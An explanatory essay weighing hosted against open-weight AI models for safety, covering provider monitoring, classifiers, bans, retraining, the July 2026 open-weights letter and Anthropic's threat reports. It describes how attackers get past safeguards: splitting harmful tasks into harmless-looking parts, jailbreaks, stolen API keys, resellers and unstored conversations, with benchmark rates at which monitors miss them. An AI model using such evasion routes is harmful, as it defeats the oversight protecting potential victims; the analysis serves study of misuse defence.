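# Hosted or open-weight AI models: which better serve safety through central monitoring and retraining

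## Hosted models, open weights and the argument for central monitoring

Companies that build large AI models let other people use them in two main ways. A company can keep the model on servers it controls and answer requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Or it can publish the model as a file that anyone can download and run, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. The choice matters for safety because it determines who can act when somebody uses the model to do harm. A company can watch for misuse, change the model or its filters, and shut out attackers when it hosts the model, but not when other people run their own copies.

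Defenders of open-weight models answer that hosting gives a few companies too much control and that openness has its own safety benefits. Both sides include companies with a commercial interest in the debate, and much of the evidence comes from those companies.

### Weights, requests and downloads

A language model converts the user's text into numbers, combines them arithmetically with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and converts the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output is good. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. But the finished weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

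A hosted model, also called closed-weight or proprietary, runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. When a customer types a request, the app sends the text to those servers with an account identifier. The provider (the company that runs the model) may first pass the text through a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that blocks requests it classifies as harmful. If the request passes, the main model generates an answer, which a classifier may also check before the server sends it back. The customer receives only the answer, and the provider can keep a record of the whole exchange. OpenAI (2020) described this arrangement as "text in, text out" when it announced its first commercial product, an interface to its GPT-3 models.

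Each of these steps gives the provider a place to intervene. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that as long as a developer holds the weights, it can update the filters, cut off a customer, monitor patterns of use, or shut the system down. Because every request goes to the provider's servers, a change there can reach all customers at once.

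Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computer or on rented machines without any contact with the developer. This is useful to a hospital that does not want to send patient notes to a third party. They can also study the model's internals, whereas a hosted customer sees only its answers. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. This can teach it a minority language or undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. They can also delete any filtering software that came with the model, pass the altered copy to others, and keep using an old version after the developer has found a fault and published a better one.

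Customers of hosted models can do limited fine-tuning, which some providers sell as a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. But the provider runs the training on its own machines, using examples the customer has to hand over, and keeps the resulting weights.

Large open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many users go to an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models for paying customers. The host can see the requests even though it did not build the model. Airbnb, for instance, said it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through US-based service providers, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November 2026. So someone other than the user may well be able to monitor how an open-weight model is used. But a customer who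 dislikes one host's rules can take the same weights to another host, or run them at home.

### From internal models to full open source

"Hosted" and "open" each cover part of a longer scale of access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides that scale into six levels, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose components are all released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale of seven levels, which the table condenses into six.

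| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Access through an app | Use the model in one application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Access through a programming interface | Send requests from other software and build products on the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Have the provider train a customised version | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
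| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, code and data | Study how the developer built the model as well, sometimes under licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The three rows from app access to fine-tuning cover hosted models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if the training data and code stay private. News reports and company announcements often call such models "open source", but strictly that term also requires the developer to release the code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the model. Meta's Llama models do not qualify, because their licence conditions are restrictive and Meta publishes only the code for running them, not for training them. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, is one of the few large models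 that do.

For monitoring, the important division in the table is between the last hosted row and the first open-weight one. A company can release a hosted model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, watched for misuse, and published the full weights after seeing none that it considered significant. If it had seen serious misuse a month later, it could have done nothing about the copies already in circulation. Licence terms do little to change this, since someone who intends to commit a crime with a model is unlikely to worry about breaching its licence. Theft could also put a hosted model's weights beyond its owner's control, though no confirmed case was publicly known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

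### The argument for hosting, in five premises

The safety argument for hosting dates back to the first commercial language models. In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an interface instead of publishing it. The first was revenue. The second was that so large a model was difficult and expensive to run, which would have kept smaller firms from using it. The third was that an interface made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI said that because nobody could predict what people would do with the model, it "feels inherently safer" to keep access adjustable.

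Toby Shevlane turned this into a general theory in *Structured access* (2022). He argues that the developer should let people use an AI system at arm's length, restrict how they use it, and prevent them from modifying it to get around the restrictions. In a short summary, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, he links the idea to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them. Even if a developer learns of a serious harm late, it can still withdraw a model it hosts or limit what the model does.

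OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without OpenAI noticing. OpenAI is an interested party describing its own success, and its account shows that it caught some attackers but not how many it missed. Still, its reasoning about hardware is sound.

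Put together, the argument that hosted models serve safety better rests on five premises:

1. The provider sees misuse of its model.
2. It can turn what it sees into a block that works.
3. The block reaches every copy of the model in use, and users cannot remove it.
4. An attacker whom the provider has blocked has no equally capable model to turn to.
5. The provider will use this power well.

None of them has to hold perfectly, since a filter that stops most attackers is still useful. But they depend on one another. Spotting misuse achieves little if the provider's only remedy also produces many false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard flags or blocks), or if attackers quickly find another jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). Even an excellent block on one model won't prevent much harm if the attacker can download a different model that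 can do the same task.

How often that happens depends on the capability lag, the time between a hosted model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The lag also affects marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A new open-weight model adds little if an equally capable one is already available. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI expected the capabilities of the best models of the time to spread widely eventually, and it wanted governments to use the interval to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. On that view, hosting gives governments time to prepare, which is a weaker claim than the fourth premise.

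Hosted and open-weight models differ most plainly on the premise about reach, which is that a block gets to every copy and stays there. Researchers are trying to narrow the difference by improving tamper resistance, the degree to which a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights. If they succeeded completely, an open-weight model would keep the safeguards it had at release, but its developer still couldn't add new ones to copies already in circulation.

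Whether a provider will use its power well depends more on institutions than on software. Shevlane, who favoured hosting, noted early on that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to allow. He suggested that a neutral third party might take over such decisions, perhaps followed by government regulation. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, found that choosing any release method involves a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk.

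A reader can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premises concern only the misuse that a provider can prevent. If open weights let outside researchers find flaws, or let defenders protect themselves in ways that hosted models do not allow, those benefits could outweigh the value of preventing that misuse. The next sections test each premise and then examine these benefits.

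### The letter and the reply of July 2026

In July 2026 the dispute became a question of US policy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models in performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers, which it accused of stealing American research through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

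On 24 July Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Its signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control, and modified versions are difficult to trace or ..." But they argue that closed models are no safer by default, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". Open weights, they say, let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and build safeguards, and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. Hugging Face gave an example of such defensive use that same week, when it said it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself against a cyberattack because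 hosted models restrict security work, as CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reported.

The letter relies heavily on the history of open-source software, where public code proved at least as secure as secret code. The comparison is weaker than it looks because open-source programmers can read the code to see what it does, and their fixes go into a shared version that other people have reason to adopt. The developer of an open-weight model usually keeps the training data and code private, and cannot make anyone install a repaired version. The signatories offer no measurements to show that openness makes models safer. They also do not claim that anyone can monitor an open-weight model, so they mostly dispute the last of the five premises, about trusting the provider, and the idea that the misuse providers prevent is the main consideration.

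Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, a danger he considers the same whether or not the weights are public. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to an army.

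He discusses open weights as part of his secondary worry, which covers misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks and models whose own aims have gone wrong. He argues that open-weight models may carry "a higher risk than closed models" because developers can hardly safeguard them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. He rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily obtained materials, while a defence takes years to develop and deliver. He asks for controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and he wants the testing to determine how much extra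 risk openness brings.

One of his arguments is hard to reconcile with the case for hosting. He reasons that banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would not reduce misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That seems right, but it also means that bad actors can already get the models, and he thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. An attacker whom Anthropic blocks may therefore be able to switch to a Chinese model, which would contradict the fourth premise. By November the administration had still not restricted Chinese AI companies, and officials were discussing a milder rule that would make American firms disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times.

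Both sides have clear commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and publishes open models of its own. Microsoft's chief executive had argued that open models would help customers control their AI costs. Together AI and Fireworks AI, which also signed, make their money by running other companies' open-weight models. Anthropic makes its money from hosted models. It reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island*. Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this "has never been my goal".

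Google and OpenAI do not fit neatly into either camp. Both sell hosted models, and neither signed the first version of the letter, which had 25 signatories according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. They signed over the following weekend, and the list later grew to more than two hundred organisations. Both also publish open-weight models, Google with its Gemma family and OpenAI with gpt-oss, so a restriction on open weights would have affected them too. Signing required little of them, since the letter commits nobody to releasing anything, and Axios noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on closed models for their business. *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, in The Indian Express, quotes Huang as saying, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models."

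Both sides have so much money at stake that the most reliable statements are probably those that go against the speaker's interest. In the letter, companies that profit from open weights admit, in agreement with Anthropic, that a developer cannot take back weights it has released. Amodei admits that a ban would do nothing about misuse.

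## What a provider can see of misuse

The case for hosting assumes that a provider can see misuse of its model. The company could in principle read every request, but there are far too many, so it relies on software to pick out the tiny share that someone will examine. The misuse it sees therefore depends on what the software can recognise and whether the conversation still exists when someone looks for it.

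### From one request to an investigation

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of customers the company caught and banned, with examples of monitoring at every stage.

Monitoring starts during the conversation, when a safety classifier quickly blocks or allows the exchange based mostly on its text. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company uses real-time classifiers on its more capable models to stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons, and exempts some customers after vetting them manually. It gives models it considers less dangerous lighter protection, such as training to refuse harmful requests and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

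The company can also go back over stored conversations. With no customer waiting for an answer, it can use slower software, compare conversations held weeks apart, and search old records for a pattern it has only just learned about. Anthropic did something like this when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company can look for images of child abuse more simply, by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with those of known images. Using this method and classifiers, Anthropic (2026) found and reported 5,005 items to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material, in the second half of 2025.

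One person can hold dozens of accounts, so analysts try to work out which ones belong together by looking for shared servers, shared network addresses and repeated habits. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, always in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. In another case, about 70 news websites that looked independent ran on the same infrastructure, which investigators traced to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency.

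Human investigators then read the conversations, check names and claims against public records, and try to establish who is behind the account. Users often help them unintentionally. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions, for example, used foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location, but told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Investigators also see plans that nobody else outside the operation has seen. A social media company usually discovers an influence campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas the provider may see someone drafting them.

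If the investigators conclude that an account broke the rules, the company bans it, uses what it learned to improve its filters, and may warn governments, other AI developers or the owners of affected platforms. Companies also receive warnings. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban, which led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

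### Nine months of cases

Anthropic released a threat report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation.

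Anthropic saw some very serious misuse of Claude. A Russian espionage group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A group in northern Yemen wrote guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to ask why. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic may have missed other misuse, but in these cases it learned details that a government would normally need spies or recovered hardware to find out.

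Anthropic describes nine influence operations and explains how it found each one. It found seven through its own detection systems or investigations and two through outside tips, one from OpenAI and one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner. One of the biology investigations began after a classifier block. For many of the cyber cases, Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention.

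It is also patchy on how long the activity lasted. The table gives the cases with the clearest figures.

| Activity | Time stated | What happened in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist attacks on European political groups | About a month | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Attacks on several organisations, including a French retail chain |
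| Bird flu research from an unsupported region | Several weeks | Thousands of messages |
| Dating apps with undisclosed AI personas | At least two weeks | About 2.36 million messages |
| A reseller serving more than a dozen customers | Days | Tens of thousands of messages |

Two of the influence operations probably ran for at least two months before Anthropic stopped them. The network of 70 websites published a burst of near-identical articles on 11 September 2025, and a former editor of a Russian state outlet was using Claude to spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September. The report covers operations disrupted from December onwards. By contrast, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform while the project was still a pilot.

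Weeks of delay matter more for some crimes than for others. An influence campaign needs time to gather an audience, and most of the campaigns in the report had not found one. But the ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An analyst who reviews conversations a day later can't prevent a theft that fast, but can help the victim recover and perhaps protect the next one.

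### Five biology cases

In the biology cases Anthropic could read much of what the users wrote and still could not tell whether the work was legitimate.

The blocked request, in May 2026, was for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks or months of severe pain, so that it spread more easily and evaded the immune system. This is called gain-of-function research, and it can help people develop vaccines but also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilians were in charge, but the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where the company does not offer it.

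Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only two weak models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that their help was mainly clerical. In the third case, a reseller's customer used the far stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the proposal was about weakening the virus by removing a gene. Anthropic points out that knowing which genes defeat the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to strengthen the virus.

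The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One was looking for new painkillers using a method that could also have produced paralysing agents. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. Classifiers hardly interfered with either researcher, as Anthropic intended. It had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge original research by specialists.

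Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* noted that Anthropic does not allege that any of the researchers intended harm. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from an unsupported region, which is much easier to establish than intent to harm.

Reading more of the conversations might not have settled the question. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Researchers who do not know what their work is for cannot reveal its purpose in their messages. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. That seems sensible, but in doing so Anthropic also admits that monitoring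 what people ask is not enough in this field, and that the provider needs to know who they are.

### 832 accounts and 1.45 million bans

Case studies are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied it more systematically in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published by Anthropic. They examined 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up measures of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

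Most of the 832 users wanted help before an attack, with 560 using Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score also draws partly on Anthropic's own classifiers. If the company improved these during the year, it could have changed both which accounts it caught and how dangerous they looked. The 832 accounts were also selected for having enough recorded detail to classify. The study can therefore describe how a certain group of banned hackers used Claude, but it can't establish how fast such hacking is growing.

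The highest-scoring actor, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for a person. A detector that counts suspicious techniques would therefore have trouble distinguishing such a group from a low-risk user.

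The company's total number of bans is much larger. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. Its next update (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and the company reported 1.45 million for the second half. The 2025 total is about 2,600 times the number of accounts in the cyber study, which covered nearly the same twelve months.

These totals do not measure misuse either. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or connecting from a country it does not serve, and it gives no breakdown by reason. One fraudulent reseller can account for thousands of bans. In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals, and 1,700 (about 3%) succeeded. That could mean Anthropic makes few mistakes, or that many of the people it bans by mistake don't appeal. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the number of bans doubled during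 2025 because more people misused Claude, because detection improved, or because somebody automated the creation of fake accounts.

### Caught out of how many?

Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its threat report and that they are not typical. Even a complete list of the operations it detected would leave out those it missed. A company that catches 30 operations might have caught nearly all of 32 or a small fraction of 3,000. Calculating a detection rate requires the total, which neither the case studies nor the ban figures include.

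Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The finding may well be right, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if an attacker had avoided detection. Anthropic also gains commercially if readers conclude that monitoring works.

Google published a threat tracker on covert distillation in 2026, and OpenAI has been drawing attention to the same practice since early 2025, according to Anthropic. These disclosures are useful as warnings, but readers can't use them to rank the companies, because a provider that searches harder finds more misuse and so looks worse.

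A few cases give some idea of what a single provider misses. Two of the nine influence cases reached Anthropic through outsiders, so its own systems evidently hadn't flagged them in time. The dating-app business divided its work among several AI providers, so each could see only its own part. Claude wrote the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for human workers to send, and a third model made the pictures. If two companies searched independently for the same operations and published how far their lists overlapped, statisticians could estimate how many both had missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Companies would have to share far more than occasional tips to make such an estimate possible.

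### Stolen keys, resellers and unstored conversations

Some gaps in monitoring come from how people access a hosted model. A business usually connects its software to the model with an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer. Anyone who steals the key can send requests at the customer's expense, and the provider's records will show the customer's name. The hacktivist in the table used stolen keys for the whole month's campaign, which hid the requests among the owners' traffic.

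Resellers cause a similar problem because they prevent the provider from judging a request by what the same user asked before. They buy or steal access and sell it on, often to people in countries where the provider does not operate. The account someone used to obtain the orthopoxvirus application carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A reseller can also spread one person's requests over many accounts.

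Some customers have zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not keep their conversations. A classifier may still check a request when it arrives, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later has no record of the conversation to read. The platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

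Even a complete record may contain nothing that looks wrong. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find goods for government and defence customers and get around European export controls, but each request was for something mundane, such as a price quotation, a tender document or a list of suppliers. Safeguards refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user developing malware, but were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller jobs. The dating-app operator's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. The fraud was telling customers that the personas were human, which no single exchange showed.

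### A test with known attackers

Researchers can measure how much a monitor misses if they know in advance which requests come from attackers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, constructed a test of this sort. Their imagined attacker has two models, a weak one that will answer anything and a strong hosted one that refuses harmful questions. The attacker divides a harmful task into harmless-looking questions for the strong model, and the weak model puts the answers together. They define the benefit to the attacker, which they call misuse uplift, as

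$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the share of a set of harmful tasks $T$ that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ is the share that the weak model completes alone.

The test works only if the tasks are too hard for the weak model and harmful enough that the strong one refuses them. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn existing multiple-choice questions into about 4,800 that were more dangerous. They kept a question if several capable models with few restrictions agreed on the answer, two Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. Its middle column shows the best result from four conventional jailbreak methods.

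| Strong model | Asked directly | Best conventional jailbreak | Task divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Dividing the task made the biggest difference with GPT-5, which was the most resistant to other methods. It answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the parts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions when asked directly, a conventional jailbreak worked better than dividing the task.

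The researchers then tested whether a monitor could detect the attacks. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Llama Guard, a freely available safety classifier, got 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. After further training on examples of the attacks it would face, its scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

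In the next test, the monitor assessed each user's history instead of single requests. From a history of 10 to 400 requests, it selected up to 30 of the most suspicious, and a model then judged them together. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. So a provider that keeps its users' past requests can detect more misuse if its model is good enough to connect them. But false positives still increased considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's traffic.

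I would not treat these numbers as any real company's detection rates. The test used 50 multiple-choice questions and small public classifiers, and most of the strong models it included are now old. Providers have better tools and can also use network and payment data. But Brown and colleagues assumed that the monitor could trace every request to the right user, which stolen keys and resellers prevent.

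### One real flag in a hundred

Even an excellent detector can flag far more harmless requests than malicious ones, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that its detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It will flag 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged requests will be malicious.

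In general, if $p$ is the share of requests that are malicious, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If one request in 100,000 is malicious, and the provider flags 99% of malicious requests and 0.1% of harmless ones, only 0.98% of flagged requests are malicious. Catching every malicious request would barely raise that share. To raise it to about half, the provider would have to wrongly flag only one harmless request in 100,000, a hundredth of the current rate.

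How much harm false flags do depends on how the provider responds to them. If it only refuses the flagged request, it annoys a customer once in every thousand requests. If an employee spends five minutes reviewing each flag, the work takes more than 8,400 hours, or a full working day for over a thousand people. If the provider bans the user or calls the police because of a single flag, it will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

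Detection improves a lot if the provider can count flags by account. Suppose the 100 million requests come from a million accounts that send 100 each, and 20 of those accounts send all the malicious requests, 50 each. Each malicious account will collect about 50 flags. An innocent account will collect a tenth of a flag on average, and if wrong flags fall at random, almost certainly none will collect five or more. The provider could review every account with at least five flags and find nearly all of the attackers and nobody else.

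Wrong flags cluster on certain users. A virologist or a security tester asks suspicious-looking questions all day, and a detector that wrongly flags one of them will probably wrongly flag the next. Attackers can also spread out their requests. If the 1,000 malicious requests came from 1,000 different accounts, they would give each account at most one flag, and about 95,000 innocent accounts would also have one. These figures are invented, and real rates are not public, but the example shows why providers put so much effort into linking accounts and why resellers make that work harder.

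### The cost to privacy

All of this requires the provider to look at what its users write. In the example, human reviewers who checked every flag would open about 100,000 innocent exchanges to find 990 malicious ones. Some of these exchanges would be very personal. People confided in the dating-app personas about serious illness and acute distress, without knowing that they were talking to Claude or that an AI company might later examine the conversation.

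Monitoring can expose people who never chose to use the provider. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. As a result, Anthropic's investigators came across a technology company's internal plans, working passwords for a Russian government database, and camera footage of a person under surveillance in Chengdu. The investigators were looking into a real abuse, and the developers bear most of the blame, but the customers did not know that Anthropic could see their data.

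Governments can also obtain stored conversations. An American agency can require a company to preserve a user's data for 90 days while the agency seeks authority to obtain them, and it has further powers to demand information under national security law. For 2024, Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives, affecting between 0 and 99 accounts. Those numbers are small, but the company now stores more conversations, and a thief could want them as much as a government. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers do not add to that store.

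Some monitoring methods affect privacy more than others. A classifier can check a request without storing it, but providers need stored records to find harmful tasks split across requests, link accounts and investigate old cases. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require providers to keep some data. Zero data retention protects customers such as hospitals and law firms, but it removes the records an investigator would need, so a provider can't offer it widely and also catch slower, more careful attackers.

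As a compromise, a provider could keep only the requests that look suspicious. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested needs at most 30 requests per user, which is far less intrusive than keeping a full history. But it would still keep every user's most sensitive-looking requests, and the users with the most alarming files would include many virologists and security testers who had done nothing wrong.

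## Turning detected misuse into a block

The second premise of the argument for hosting is that the provider can turn misuse it detects into a block that works. It can ban the person it catches, but other people may know the same trick. A block that also turned away many honest customers would be hard to keep in place, so false positives matter as much as missed attacks.

### Bans, classifiers and retraining

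The quickest response is to cut off the account. This takes almost no effort and affects one customer, but that customer can often open another account, as the operator behind the chikungunya application did within days. A ban also leaves the jailbreak working for anyone else who knows it. A provider that has to stop everyone immediately can switch off the whole model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but that also ends all legitimate use.

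A much slower response is to retrain the model itself, adding examples of the attack with a refusal as the correct answer. The same weights produce everything the model writes, so training it to refuse one kind of request can make it worse at something unrelated, and the developer has to test all the model's abilities again. Attackers have also found this kind of training fairly easy to get around. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that even some of the best methods for hardening a model failed publicly within hours of release. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that many effective jailbreaks against the trained refusals of most current models are widely known.

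Retraining the safety classifier takes longer than a ban but is far less work than retraining the main model. The classifier Peng and colleagues used has 8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. The provider can replace the classifier without changing the main model, but it has to pay for the computing needed to check each request, and it risks more false positives.

Because the classifier is separate from the model, someone who gets past the model's refusals has not necessarily got past the main defence. After the release of Claude Fable 5, a researcher posted what he said was a jailbreak of the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only bypassed the model's conversational refusals, a weakness that nearly all language models have long had, and that its classifiers against the most dangerous uses were still working.

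According to its risk report, Anthropic chooses how to respond to a jailbreak by considering how widely known it is, how well and how broadly it works, how much effort each fix would take, and how that fix would affect legitimate users. A provider can combine responses, for example by banning an account immediately and training a better classifier over the following week.

### How to repair a classifier

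Peng and colleagues named the approach "jailbreak rapid response". They argued that since nobody had built a model that resists every attack, companies should put more effort into noticing new attacks and blocking them quickly.

The provider first needs at least one example of the attack. It may come from monitoring, another company, or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful questions in a field such as biology. More than 100 hackers a month have taken part on average since May 2025.

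A classifier trained on a single example of an attack may learn to recognise its exact wording and miss the next version. So the provider has another language model summarise how the attack works and write similar ones aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues, who call this proliferation, generated 1,000 attempts for each type of attack. They trained the classifier on these and on ordinary requests labelled as harmless. Without the ordinary requests, it could learn to block anything that superficially resembled an attack.

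The trained classifier gives every request a score, and the provider has to decide how high a score leads to a block. It can do this by choosing the false positive rate it is willing to accept, $f$, and then finding the threshold $\theta$ for which

$$P(\text{score} > \theta \mid \text{harmless}) = f$$

If the provider accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, for example, it can score 100,000 harmless requests and set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. The classifier will then block 100 of them, as well as any attacks that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, so the provider must compare the old and new classifiers at the same false positive rate to tell whether retraining helped. Peng and colleagues set their threshold so that the retrained classifier refused as many requests as the original had.

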